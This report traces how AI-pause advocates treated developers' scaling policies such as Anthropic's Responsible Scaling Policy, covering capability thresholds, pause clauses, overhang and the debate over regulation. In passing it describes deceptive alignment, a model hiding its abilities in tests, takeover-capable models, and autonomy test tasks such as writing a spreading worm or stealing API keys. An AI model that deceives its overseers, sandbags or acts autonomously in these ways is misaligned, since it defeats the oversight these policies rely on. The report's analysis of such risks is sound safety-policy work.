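# How advocates of an AI pause have dealt with developers' scaling policies: opposition, conditional support or neglect

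## What scaling policies promise and what pause advocates want

In a scaling policy, an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities would make it add safeguards to its models, or stop building stronger ones until the safeguards exist. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. Other companies followed with policies under different names, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. By December 2025 there were twelve such policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research group that devised the idea of scaling policies. Eight of the twelve gave conditions under which the company would halt development.

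When the first scaling policy appeared, a public campaign had already spent six months calling for a similar-sounding measure, a halt to the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. This report uses "pause advocates" for the people behind that campaign and others who shared its aim. They disagreed about what to make of a company that promised to stop later, under conditions it wrote itself.

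### The parts of a scaling policy

The idea came from ARC Evals, a team that tested language models for dangerous abilities at the Alignment Research Center, a Californian nonprofit. ARC Evals was then planning to become an independent organisation, which it did under the name METR. A week after Anthropic's announcement, the team published a general account of the idea, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), and credited much of the intellectual content to Paul Christiano, the Center's founder.

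Under its definition, an RSP specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and when continuing to deploy or scale up models would become too dangerous. "Scaling" includes larger training runs as well as better fine-tuning, tools and prompting, since any of these can make a model more capable.

ARC Evals wanted a good policy to have five parts:

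- **Limits:** the specific observations about a model's capabilities that would show further scaling to be unsafe, or possibly unsafe.
- **Protections:** the safeguards that the developer needs in order to contain catastrophic risks.
- **Evaluation:** the procedure for catching early warning signs. Its main tool is the capability evaluation, a test of whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried.
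- **Response:** what the developer does if a model passes the limits and protections cannot catch up quickly, including whether it is prepared to pause.
- **Accountability:** how outsiders can check that the developer keeps its word, and how it avoids changing the policy in a rushed or opaque way.

The worked example was a model that can walk a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols for making a bioweapon. Its developer needs to ensure that users cannot get this help from the model and that nobody can steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run it without its safeguards. A developer that cannot prevent misuse must not deploy the model, even inside the company, but it may keep developing such models. A developer that cannot secure the weights must protect them as well as it can and stop building models of that kind until its security improves.

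Adequate safeguards for some capabilities might be a long way off. If a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so hasten the arrival of a model that could, the safeguards might depend on advances in basic science whose timing nobody can predict. METR allowed that a policy might commit to an indefinite pause in such a case. It also allowed that a cautious developer might continue scaling if it judged that reckless rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own scaling was no longer safe.

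In September 2023 ARC Evals presented all this as "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted moratoriums and people who thought it too early to worry. The two camps could agree on tests even if they disagreed about the odds of catastrophe. If the tests were accurate, development would halt where dangerous capabilities appeared and continue where they did not. On 26 October, ARC Evals replaced "middle ground" with "broad appeal" and added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. METR explained in a footnote that readers had worried the text would suggest that conditional pauses were a good substitute for an immediate pause, even if the world could achieve one "globally and reliably".

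### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic (2023) limited its policy to catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the company's view, such a catastrophe could happen if people misused a model, for instance to make weapons, or if a model acted autonomously against its makers' intentions. To manage both risks, the company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when they handle pathogens. Each level sets out, for models of a given capability, the containment measures the company needs before it may train or store a model and the deployment measures it needs before anyone may use one.

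| Level | Capability | Containment | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No risk of catastrophe, e.g. a chess program or a language model from 2018 | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous capability, too weak or unreliable to matter in practice; Claude 2 and, in Anthropic's view, its rivals in 2023 | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, published model descriptions |
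| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to beat and that makes theft expensive for states | Experts try to draw out catastrophic help and fail; automated detection of misuse |
| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

The policies then work only if developers notice in time that a model has reached the next level. Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed without any improvement in training methods, so a better algorithm counts in the same way as more chips.

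Anthropic aimed to make the tests trigger early, with a margin of about six times in effective compute. If the real danger begins at 60 units, a test with a sixfold margin triggers at 10. A model tested at 9.9 units would fall just below the trigger and continue training until the next test, after a fourfold increase, at 39.6 units. In the worst case, then, the company would stop with a margin of about 1.5 times remaining. This holds only if the trigger is in fact six times below the danger, and Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put an upper bound on what a model can do.

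To test for autonomy, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that a human expert could each finish in two to eight hours. One was to write a simple worm, driven by a language model, that spreads to unprotected machines on a network. Another was to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's API and steal the access keys of customers who mistype the real API's address. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. The tasks were placeholders that Anthropic expected to change substantially.

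If a model trips a threshold and the safeguards for the next level are ready, the company switches them on and continues training. If they are not ready, it pauses training and studies the model, and what follows depends on the finding:

- The test was too cautious and the model is nowhere near the next level. Anthropic writes new tests, amends the policy and resumes.
- The model is close to the next level. Training stays halted until the company has defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
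- The model has already passed into the next level. The company locks down the weights at once, and senior staff, including the chief executive, decide whether to delete them.

Under another rule, if a model already on sale turns out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would take on no new customers for it and check existing uses for serious danger.

Anthropic backed these steps with a pause clause, which committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's later statement on the British government's proposals, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

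The clause's guarantee was limited because Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, the level at which it guessed that a model might replicate itself in the real world or become the main source of danger in a field such as biological weapons. In September 2023, nobody could know what safeguards the company would require of itself at that level. Anthropic promised to write the definition before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and compared the whole procedure to "building the airplane while flying it".

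The other feature was a rule that let Anthropic's board of directors change any part of the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with the power to appoint some of the directors. The board did not need the trustees' consent, but the company had to publish a change before acting on it. Anthropic expected most changes to be small, but it foresaw a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It said that it would then consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible. The promise to pause bound Anthropic only as long as the board left it in place, and the company withdrew it in February 2026.

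### What pause advocates asked for in 2023

The best-known request for a halt was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March. The institute, a think tank founded in 2014, works to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the halt to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange such a halt quickly. By early May the letter had more than 27,000 signatures.

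The pause proposed in the letter would have left most AI work alone. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) explains that it concerned only a very small number of developers, and that a threshold on training compute could identify the runs that had to stop. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute admitted that the letter's wider reforms, including new regulators and liability for harm, would take longer than six months, but it hoped the pause would build the political will for them. Anthropic's policy, published half a year later, was a safety protocol of a sort, but the company wrote it for itself and did not stop training first.

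Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign the letter. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has studied the dangers of smarter-than-human AI for two decades. A six-month pause was better than nothing, he wrote in TIME on 29 March, but the letter asked for too little. He expected that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and he thought that making one safely could take thirty years or more of further work. He wanted a moratorium on large training runs that was "indefinite and worldwide", without exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, states would track every sale of the specialised chips used for AI training, cap the computing power that anyone may use for a training run, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. They should also be willing to launch an airstrike on a data centre in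 a country outside the agreement. Yudkowsky also thought that a laboratory could cross a critical threshold without noticing, whereas scaling policies assume that tests will give warning.

MIRI was divided over the letter, since its executive director, Nate Soares, did sign it. The institute's researchers later developed the idea of a shutdown into a draft treaty. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presents this treaty with an international body to monitor AI development and enforce bans on large-scale training.

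The third request came from a protest group, PauseAI. Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, and it has since grown into an international network of volunteers. For its first protest, outside Microsoft's offices in Brussels, PauseAI (2023) argued that companies would not risk their competitive positions by stopping voluntarily, and that single countries also had reasons not to go first. It concluded that governments had to impose the pause together, starting with a summit. Meindertsma repeated the demand for an international moratorium to Euronews (2023) in June.

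PauseAI's standing proposal calls for a halt on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 "until we know how to build them safely ...". The October 2024 version (PauseAI, 2024) set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations of training compute, 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), or any system likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. The proposal exempts narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to approve large training runs and new deployments. By October 2024 the group also wanted individual countries, above all the United States, to act without waiting for a treaty.

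### Kinds of halt

These requests differ in what would end the halt. A pause ends when stated resumption conditions are met. These are what someone must show before a paused developer may continue. The open letter asked for protocols and a pause of at least six months. PauseAI set no date, but made safety and democratic control its resumption conditions. Yudkowsky wanted a stop, which has no planned end, or one that its supporters expect to be decades away. The distinction is not always clear, because PauseAI accepts that controlling such systems may be impossible, in which case its pause would never end.

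A conditional pause is a promise to halt only if a named danger appears before the matching safeguards are ready. Anthropic's clause is one, and *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* suggested calling the whole class of documents "Conditional Pause Commitments". Several developers can also make the promise together. The paper *Coordinated Pausing* examined how all of them might pause once one had found sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model.

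Anthropic's conditional pause differs from PauseAI's pause mainly in its default. Under Anthropic's policy, training continues until a test gives the company a reason to stop. PauseAI would halt training now and let an international agency decide whether there was enough reason to resume. Both schemes use capability evaluations, though PauseAI warns against relying on them alone.

Finally, a partial pause covers only some countries, activities or inputs. The open letter proposed a partial pause that would have stopped the largest training runs but not work on smaller models or the manufacture of chips. Yudkowsky's plan went further and covered chips and data centres, though he would have considered an exception for systems trained solely on problems in biology.

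### Three stances toward the policies

Pause advocates have taken three positions on scaling policies since September 2023. Some oppose the policies as a way for companies to keep scaling with a better conscience and reputation. Many of these opponents call this safety-washing, which means making a dangerous activity look safe without making it safe. Opponents have included Connor Leahy, who signed the open letter as chief executive of the London AI company Conjecture, and ControlAI, a campaign group headed by Andrea Miotti, who had come from Conjecture.

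Others endorse the policies with conditions. They would accept a halt if they could get one, but they argue that a weaker measure deserves support when the preferred one is out of reach. Their conditions range from better tests to laws that make a company's promises legally binding. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued for endorsement in *RSPs are pauses done right* and called good policies a necessary first step.

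The remaining group leaves the policies aside and works on legislation, treaties and public opinion. Its members may think the policies are bad or merely irrelevant, but they do not campaign against them. In PauseAI's first campaign, four months before any scaling policy existed, protesters were already addressing their demands to governments, even though they stood outside a company's offices.

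## Autumn 2023: the case for backing the policies as a step toward a pause

In October 2023, three people who had helped to develop scaling policies published essays on how the policies related to a pause. Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano both thought that the world would be safer if it paused at once, but they saw little prospect of that and backed the policies as a second-best option. Evan Hubinger went further and argued that a good enough policy would itself be a pause, and a better designed one than the campaigners were asking for.

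All three had ties to the companies. Hubinger was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft its RSP. Before that, he had spent three years as a research fellow at MIRI. He disclosed this at the top of *RSPs are pauses done right*. Karnofsky (2023) disclosed in *We're Not Ready* that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and had spent several months promoting scaling policies. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, told readers that he had been refining and advocating for the idea. He did not mention that he was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists him among the first five trustees, who had no financial stake in the company but were due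 to elect a majority of its board within four years.

Greg Colbourn, commenting on Karnofsky's essay, agreed so closely with its first half that he wondered how much the conflicts of interest explained the second. Nobody can settle that from the text. Such conflicts matter most where an argument depends on predicting how AI companies will behave, as all three arguments do.

### Writing the resumption condition into a policy

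Hubinger argued from three premises:

1. Anyone who wants a pause, and not a stop, has some condition in mind under which it would end.
2. Companies and governments cannot act on a general call for a pause, but they can adopt a scaling policy.
3. A scaling policy can contain whatever resumption condition the advocate prefers.

Hubinger therefore argued that pause advocates should campaign to get their condition into the policies, pressing governments as well as companies. He complained that the pause campaign had no coherent proposal and that nobody really favoured the six-month pause in the open letter. This was a fair criticism of the letter but less fair to Yudkowsky, who had already proposed specific controls on chips and training runs.

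The essay then describes how scaling policies could lead to adequate protection. This depends on the difference between capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something dangerous, and safety evaluations, which test whether it would ever try. Hubinger thought developers could make capability evaluations reliable with fine-tuning and careful engineering. Nobody knew how to build a reliable safety evaluation. As long as models are too weak to take control from humans, developers can rely mostly on capability evaluations. After that, they need to understand a model well enough to know what it would do.

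Hubinger's route runs as follows:

1. Companies promise to stop scaling when their models reach certain capabilities, and to resume only when they meet certain targets for safety and security.
2. The policies state openly that nobody knows what evidence would show that a model capable of takeover is safe. They leave that requirement blank.
3. Governments use the companies' system as the basis for binding regulation.
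4. Researchers learn to understand models well enough to rule out deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while it pursues other goals. Governments fill the blank with a test of that understanding.
5. A company whose model might be capable of takeover must pass the test before it scales further. If it fails, it has a strong reason to move resources into interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

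He presented this as one way for things to go well, and he did not expect it to happen by default.

Most of his reasons for starting with companies were political. A company gives up possible future profits more readily than present ones, so it will accept a strict rule that applies only to later models. People who doubt that language models will ever become dangerous can accept the rule too, since it would never restrict anyone if they were right. He also thought it hardly mattered which dangerous capabilities the tests covered, because he expected such capabilities to arrive together. Developers could therefore test for the ones policymakers found most alarming.

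The difficulty with the third premise is that a policy can hold any condition for ending a halt but also needs a condition for starting one, and Hubinger and the campaigners disagreed widely about what that should be. PauseAI wanted the halt to begin immediately. Anthropic's policy would then have needed a trigger set below the abilities of its existing models, and the company would have had to stop work on the day it adopted the policy. Hubinger's own account of what companies will give up implies that none would have agreed to this. His proposal suited people who thought that the danger was some way off and that tests would detect it in time, but it offered much less to Yudkowsky, who did not trust tests to give warning.

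Hubinger replied separately to people who want a stop and so have no condition for resuming. He sympathised with them but did not think a stop was realistic yet, because it would require companies and governments to give up too much at once and would not be tied to a specific danger. He thought the best way to get a stop was to follow the same route with thresholds that were "essentially impossible to meet". This works only once the policies have become law and a government can enforce the thresholds. Until then a company could amend them, as Anthropic's board had the power to do.

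A reviewer who returned to the essay at the start of 2025 made a similar point about its title, arguing that policies enforced by governments might be pauses done right, but voluntary ones were not. Hubinger answered that government regulation was already the second step in his scenario. He had also listed in the essay what advocates would have to win: policies at as many companies as possible, outside auditors to check that nobody was holding back a model's abilities in tests, mandatory policies for every laboratory, and, the item that worried him most, a legal requirement to understand the most powerful models.

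### Good and bad pauses

Karnofsky agreed with pause advocates about what the world ought to do, and he described the pause he wanted in some detail. He thought that if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and in roughly the current way, there was a chance of between 10 and 90 per cent that the world would end up run by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend. He put the chance of transformative AI arriving within a few years at more than 10 per cent. He thought that would leave no time to prepare adequate safeguards, and he was not sure that even decades would be enough.

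Karnofsky's ideal pause was global and backed by regulation. It would halt general improvements to AI capabilities, production of the chips most useful for large training runs, and research into algorithms that could contribute significantly to more capable models. Work on narrow applications would continue. The pause would end when it was clear how to make some further progress with negligible risk of catastrophe, and it would resume before developers went beyond that point. He thought this cycle of pauses and small advances might reasonably last for decades.

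He had not always held this view. But by 2023 researchers could already learn a lot from existing models, and he found it hard to rule out that a modest increase in scale would produce a dangerous model. Information security was also poor. If someone stole a model and its weights spread, others might later make it more dangerous with better tools or fine-tuning.

The trouble, as Karnofsky saw it, was that a campaign for this pause might bring about a different one. He gave four examples:

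- Some countries pause and others do not, and many researchers move to where they can continue.
- Governments ban large training runs but leave chips, algorithms and improvements to finished models alone. When the ban ends, or developers find a way around it, progress is much faster than before and the international race is more intense.
- The rules are so full of loopholes that compliance is a matter of honour. Cautious people leave the field and reckless people carry on.
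- Governments pass no regulation, or aim it at the wrong thing, such as the use of models and not their training. The cautious again drop out.

Karnofsky was unsure how bad these outcomes would be, and he illustrated his doubts with two cases. In the first, American legislation bans training runs above the scale of the best existing models until there is a scientifically convincing way to bound the risks. The ban has broad public support, but enforcement is weak at first, other countries have not joined, and nothing restrains chips or algorithms. He thought this would probably be good, because it would signal to other countries how serious the danger was and make further measures more likely. In the second, a president imposes the pause by executive order, enforcement is patchy, and the next president is likely to reverse it. He thought this would be bad, though he had little confidence in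 either judgement.

The better pause in this comparison has most of the gaps he had just warned about. It leaves out chips and algorithms and covers only one country. He accepts it because a legislature has passed it and the public supports it, so it may last and grow stricter. His objection is therefore mainly to partial pauses that are fragile. Peter Wildeford, another commenter, suspected that a president could not legally stop scaling by executive order, which would leave little reason to worry about the worse example.

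Christiano reached a similar position. He thought a pause on large training runs in the West alone would have ambiguous effects, since it might drive development into countries with laxer rules and allow faster catch-up later. But he wrote that if governments shared his view of the risk, they should already be requiring better safeguards before anyone trained larger models, or limiting how fast training compute could grow. Either policy would often cause temporary pauses.

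### Hardware that accumulates during a pause

The worry about faster catch-up is called hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) illustrates it with a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can train models with far more computing power than before, and capabilities rise very quickly until they return to their old trend. Researchers have less time to study the intermediate models, and society has less time to adapt to them.

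If a pause banned only large training runs, engineers could keep improving algorithms on smaller models while chips also improved, and these gains would accumulate until the pause ended. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay drafted in August 2023 that rejects this worry, illustrated how large the gains could be. In the commenter's example, a pause lasts three years and each year brings a new generation of chips four times as good as the last, so the same money buys 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much computing. If algorithms improve by the same factor, the combined gain is 64 × 64 = 4,096. If the largest developers also become willing to double their spending every year, the first training run after the pause is effectively about 32,000 times as large as the last one before it.

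The calculation assumes that chipmakers would invest as much during a pause as they would without one. According to the essay, they would invest less, because AI developers are among their most important customers. A pause would also reduce spending on research and infrastructure and the number of people entering the field, and developers could not make up for all of this in a few months. Another commenter accepted the argument for a thorough halt to AI research, but thought that a cap on the largest training runs would leave about 90 per cent of the problem, because existing models already had economic value and companies would continue to buy chips to run them.

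The dispute also reached the comments on Christiano's essay, where a critic argued that the worry was backwards, because scaling itself draws investment into chip production and so adds to the stock of hardware. The critic also cited AI Impacts, which had searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event held a technology back while its main input kept improving, and had failed to find a historical precedent. The closest match was the land speed record, which stalled when war broke out in 1939 and rose quickly from 1963, when a jet-engined car first broke it. Even this rise did not quite reach the earlier trend.

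AI Impacts concluded that AI progress would probably resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, though an overhang was still plausible. One of its explanations was that governments seldom lift a ban completely, and instead extend it or replace it with other rules. This is reassuring about a pause with strong political backing, but much less so about the one Karnofsky feared most, which the next president would reverse. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) considers whether a laboratory would catch up after a pause or continue at its old rate, and puts the answer "somewhere in the middle".

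Some people went much further and concluded from overhang that developers should advance AI as fast as possible so that unused hardware never piles up. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, calls this suicidal in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*. It also notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this reason in 2023 for moving quickly and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. That criticism of Altman does not apply to Karnofsky and Christiano, who both wanted the ideal pause to cover chips.

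### Who would agree to a pause

Even if a global pause that included hardware was the right policy, its supporters needed allies. Karnofsky saw three groups who would not join them. Some people found the risks far-fetched. Others took them seriously but expected safety research to keep up, and thought researchers needed more advanced models to study. A third group thought the risks small enough that it mattered more for the United States to stay ahead of other countries. He argued that all three could still support a conditional pause, which would establish the principle that the world must prepare for a pause. People could revise the conditions later, and accepting them would not rule out supporting a pause under other conditions.

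Everyone on this list was less worried than Karnofsky. He sought a compromise with people who wanted less caution, and he made no similar offer to those who wanted more.

Geoffrey Miller disputed the essay's starting point in a comment, writing that recent surveys suggested considerable public support for a strongly enforced global pause and that advocates might as well make use of it. He also thought that people in Karnofsky's circle relied too heavily on formal regulation. He argued that if the public came to regard the pursuit of general AI as reckless, the stigma could drive away researchers, funders and suppliers and shut the industry down, possibly for decades. The user kokotajlod replied that the companies were already too powerful for this. Miller answered that they employed a few thousand people in a world of eight billion, and that almost every successful moral campaign had begun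 as an informal backlash.

Ryan Greenblatt granted that the public might support a pause on scaling but doubted that they would support one on hardware. He thought that halting chip production for long enough to pause AI for more than ten years would effectively dismantle Nvidia and badly damage TSMC, which makes its chips. Many people would lose their jobs, and the stock market would fall. The public therefore seemed most likely to support a pause that left the hardware problem unsolved. Miller's surveys help show whether people like the idea of a pause, but not how many would still support it if it had these economic effects. Karnofsky himself thought that somebody should campaign for a pause, partly to find out how far the public could be mobilised.

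Christiano faced a related challenge from a commenter who wanted developers to prove that scaling was safe, because an unforeseen danger might cause a catastrophe. He agreed that unforeseen dangers were a valid concern, but did not think anyone could "move the burden of proof by fiat", because someone first had to persuade governments and developers. If he had a vote, he would choose a lower threshold than Anthropic's ASL-3, or stricter safeguards for every system larger than LLaMA, Meta's 2023 language model. But he was not the median voter, so he would make his case and then look for a compromise. The commenter replied that Christiano was among the most influential people on the subject, and should find out how many minds he could change before settling for less.

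Neither of them could know how much officials would shift toward a pause if someone of Christiano's standing asked for one. Some opponents went further and called it dishonest to want a pause but campaign for something weaker.

### The tenfold estimate

Christiano believed that a very good, well-implemented scaling policy could reduce the risk perhaps tenfold. He expected clear signs of dangerous capabilities to appear before a catastrophe. He thought realistic safety requirements would then lead developers either to control the danger or to pause once it was clear that they could not.

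In the comments, Christiano said that the tests would have to identify more than 90 per cent of unsafe systems. Catching 90 per cent would be enough to produce his tenfold reduction in risk if developers held back every system that failed until it was safe. If they held back only half of the systems that failed, 55 per cent of the risk would remain. He was accordingly more worried that developers would fail to adopt good policies and follow them than that the tests would miss a danger.

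One commenter called the tenfold figure "wild". He thought that even nearly perfect tests would lead to a pause of a few years at most, which would seldom decide the outcome, because aligning AI with human intentions might be far beyond what ordinary effort could achieve. He forecast that a strong international treaty would reduce the risk of catastrophe from about 60 per cent to 50, whereas a tenfold reduction would bring it to 6.

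Christiano answered that he had international regulation in mind, with export controls against countries that refused to take part. He said a good policy would also impose a much longer pause if alignment turned out to be extremely hard. He saw perhaps an even chance that the world could hold off on AI development for many years, given a good enough understanding of the risk. Another commenter gave examples of fields where regulation might have had effects of this size, including workplace safety. According to Wikipedia, the rate of fatal workplace accidents in the Netherlands was about 17 times lower than in the United States. The critic conceded that he had underrated strong regulation, but raised his own estimate only to a factor of about 1.25. In March 2026 he added a note to the comments on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* withdrawing his forecast about the treaty.

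A very good policy in this exchange means an enforced international regime, and no company had published anything like it. Christiano called Anthropic's RSP a significant step in the right direction and thought its ASL-3 threshold would very probably trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. He also saw plenty to improve: the tests were rough, nobody had worked out how outsiders would audit the company's security, the board could approve changes without effective independent oversight, and ASL-4 was unclear.

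He also did not think that a tenfold reduction would make scaling safe. He wrote that it was reasonable to object that a private company imposing a 1 per cent risk of extinction was not "responsible", and that a more pessimistic person might put the remaining risk above 10 per cent. He thought a durable global pause that included hardware would reduce the risk further, but he did not want it to be the only option, because it would be costly and seemed unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger.

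### From company promise to law

None of the three authors thought that voluntary promises were enough, so each had to explain why the promises would lead to regulation rather than replace it. Christiano was the most explicit, writing that he would have "significant reservations" about scaling policies if he thought that they made regulation harder. He expected them to help by giving regulators tested procedures, information about current practice and experienced people to consult, and by making it respectable to say that AI development might need serious precautions. He said that he had mostly promoted voluntary policies where the likely alternative was less action.

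Karnofsky addressed the danger that governments might see the policies as sufficient and decline to regulate, or copy them into law and go no further. He argued that if there were strong political support for rules stricter than the companies want, lawmakers would treat the industry's standards as a minimum and build on them. Without that support, strict laws would not pass anyway, and having standards that include conditional pauses would be a great gain. In both cases the policies would serve as a floor for regulation. He also said it felt "icky" to fight an improvement because people might mistake it for a solution.

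The two situations leave out an important third, in which political support is undecided and the policies influence it. A legislator who is unsure whether to act may lose interest after hearing that companies are already dealing with the matter. The voluntary standard would then have helped cause the weak support that Karnofsky assumes.

A commenter on Christiano's essay traced this disagreement to different ideas of how politics works. People who expect only one narrow opportunity to pass a law on AI have good reason to reject a useful but insufficient policy, because it would waste that opportunity. The commenter thought the belief in a single opportunity was mistaken, because small successes usually lead to larger ones. Once a regulator exists, a government can easily give it more tasks, and new leaders like to pass their own laws without repealing the old ones. *RSPs are pauses done right*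 makes the same case, citing evidence that American presidents' victories in Congress tend to make further victories easier. It adds that governments are good at dealing with a minority of reckless companies once about 80 per cent of an industry has accepted a standard.

### What the arguments predicted

The arguments rely on predictions that later events could test, though not to the same degree.

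One assumption behind this case was that companies would keep their promises when a halt became expensive. Hubinger's argument depended on them doing so until governments took over. The promise had a weak point from the beginning, because METR's model policy made an exception for cases where rivals were reckless. In February 2026, Anthropic gave a similar reason for withdrawing its commitment to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Karnofsky led the development of the revised policy.

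METR and Hubinger also expected rivals to follow Anthropic's example. METR hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and that outside criticism and practical experience would then improve all the policies. Hubinger had heard encouraging signs from other laboratories. Others did follow, but the number of policies does not show how good they were. The reviewer of Hubinger's essay noted in early 2025 that even Anthropic had not yet added requirements for ASL-4, and thought it unlikely that 80 per cent of companies would have reasonable policies in time.

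Hubinger, Christiano and Karnofsky made different predictions about regulation. Hubinger's argument depended on governments requiring the policies and eventually blocking any company that could not show it understood its most powerful models. Christiano's depended only on the policies making effective regulation more likely. Karnofsky expected the law to be stricter than what companies imposed on themselves, so a law that required only what they had already promised would count against his prediction, even though it would look like success.

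Hubinger's and Christiano's arguments also depended on tests giving warning early enough to act. Karnofsky's depended less on this, since he valued the policies chiefly for the agreement they might create. His argument can hold even if many tests are bad and many promises are broken. It fails if the policies displaced stronger government action, but there is no direct evidence that they did, only a judgement about what would have happened in 2023 if no company had published one.

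## Autumn 2023: the case for opposing the policies

Opponents of the scaling policies thought the policies were already displacing stronger government action. The British government was about to host an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park at the start of November 2023. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), a policy paper from the campaign group ControlAI, noted that "responsible capabilities scaling" was among the summit's discussion topics. People who had hoped governments would limit AI development now feared that governments would endorse the companies' own rules instead. In the weeks before the summit, they attacked both the policies and the people who supported them as a second-best option.

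### Whether supporters were hiding what they wanted

The most personal attack came on 24 October in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023), two of the founders of Conjecture. They described a way of thinking they said they had met repeatedly among safety researchers, investors and politicians. Someone believes that stopping progress toward AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work) would be great but is infeasible. They therefore campaign for something feasible and keep quiet about the stronger view, because voicing it would damage their credibility. They take care never to state anything false.

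Leahy and Alfour called this lying because it predictably leads others to believe something false, and lying for personal gain because people do it to gain influence. Scaling policies were their newest example. In their view, many supporters privately thought that a saner world would already have stopped, and that without stopping there was more than a 10 per cent chance of everyone dying, but they praised RSPs much more loudly than they voiced these beliefs. As a result, people kept telling Leahy and Alfour that they were a minority even among those who worried about AI.

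The essay criticized Paul Christiano most sharply, calling his silence the loudest. He was an obvious target because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* credited the framework to him and ARC Evals. The essay added that he could easily prove it wrong by writing publicly that a saner world would stop.

Christiano published something close to that on the same day, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He had written the essay the week before because several people had asked for his views, so it was not a reply to the accusation. He wrote that the safest action in an ideal world would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared, but that the current risk was low enough for a company or country to defend continuing if it had a good enough plan for noticing and reacting to danger. In a comment on the essay, he denied ever hiding his views. He said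 he often pointed out that building AI later and more slowly would be safer, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult.

A more general reply appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a copy of the essay signed Leahy and Gabe. A commenter addressed as Daniel made a simple version of the second-best argument, comparing supporters of scaling policies to someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it is more likely to pass. The commenter argued that such a person is dishonest only if they conceal their preference for $20 elsewhere.

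The minimum-wage analogy works as a defense of anyone who has made both preferences public, and by the end of October that included Christiano and Karnofsky. It is a weaker defense of ARC Evals, which had presented scaling policies in September as a middle ground and changed the wording two days after Leahy and Alfour's essay appeared. The analogy also cannot show that the weaker measure is worth having. A $15 minimum wage is a law that employers have to obey, whereas a scaling policy in 2023 was more like an employer's promise to raise wages under certain conditions, which the employer could revise.

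Ryan Greenblatt, who disclosed that he was friendly with many of the people the essay criticised, thought it got their beliefs wrong and failed to distinguish a halt to large training runs from a halt to all AI progress, including chips and algorithms. Many of them doubted that stopping the training runs alone would help much, and thought that stopping the rest would be extremely hard. Many also thought that measures other than a pause could bring the risk below 10 per cent. Greenblatt himself thought that well-implemented RSPs, required by a regulator, could reduce it to below 5 per cent. If he ran the United States, he would probably slow scaling considerably, but he would mostly impose safety standards similar to RSPs, because strong international coordination was lacking. Daniel Filan replied that someone in that position would be very well placed to seek such coordination, and certainly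 would not get it without telling other countries what the United States wanted.

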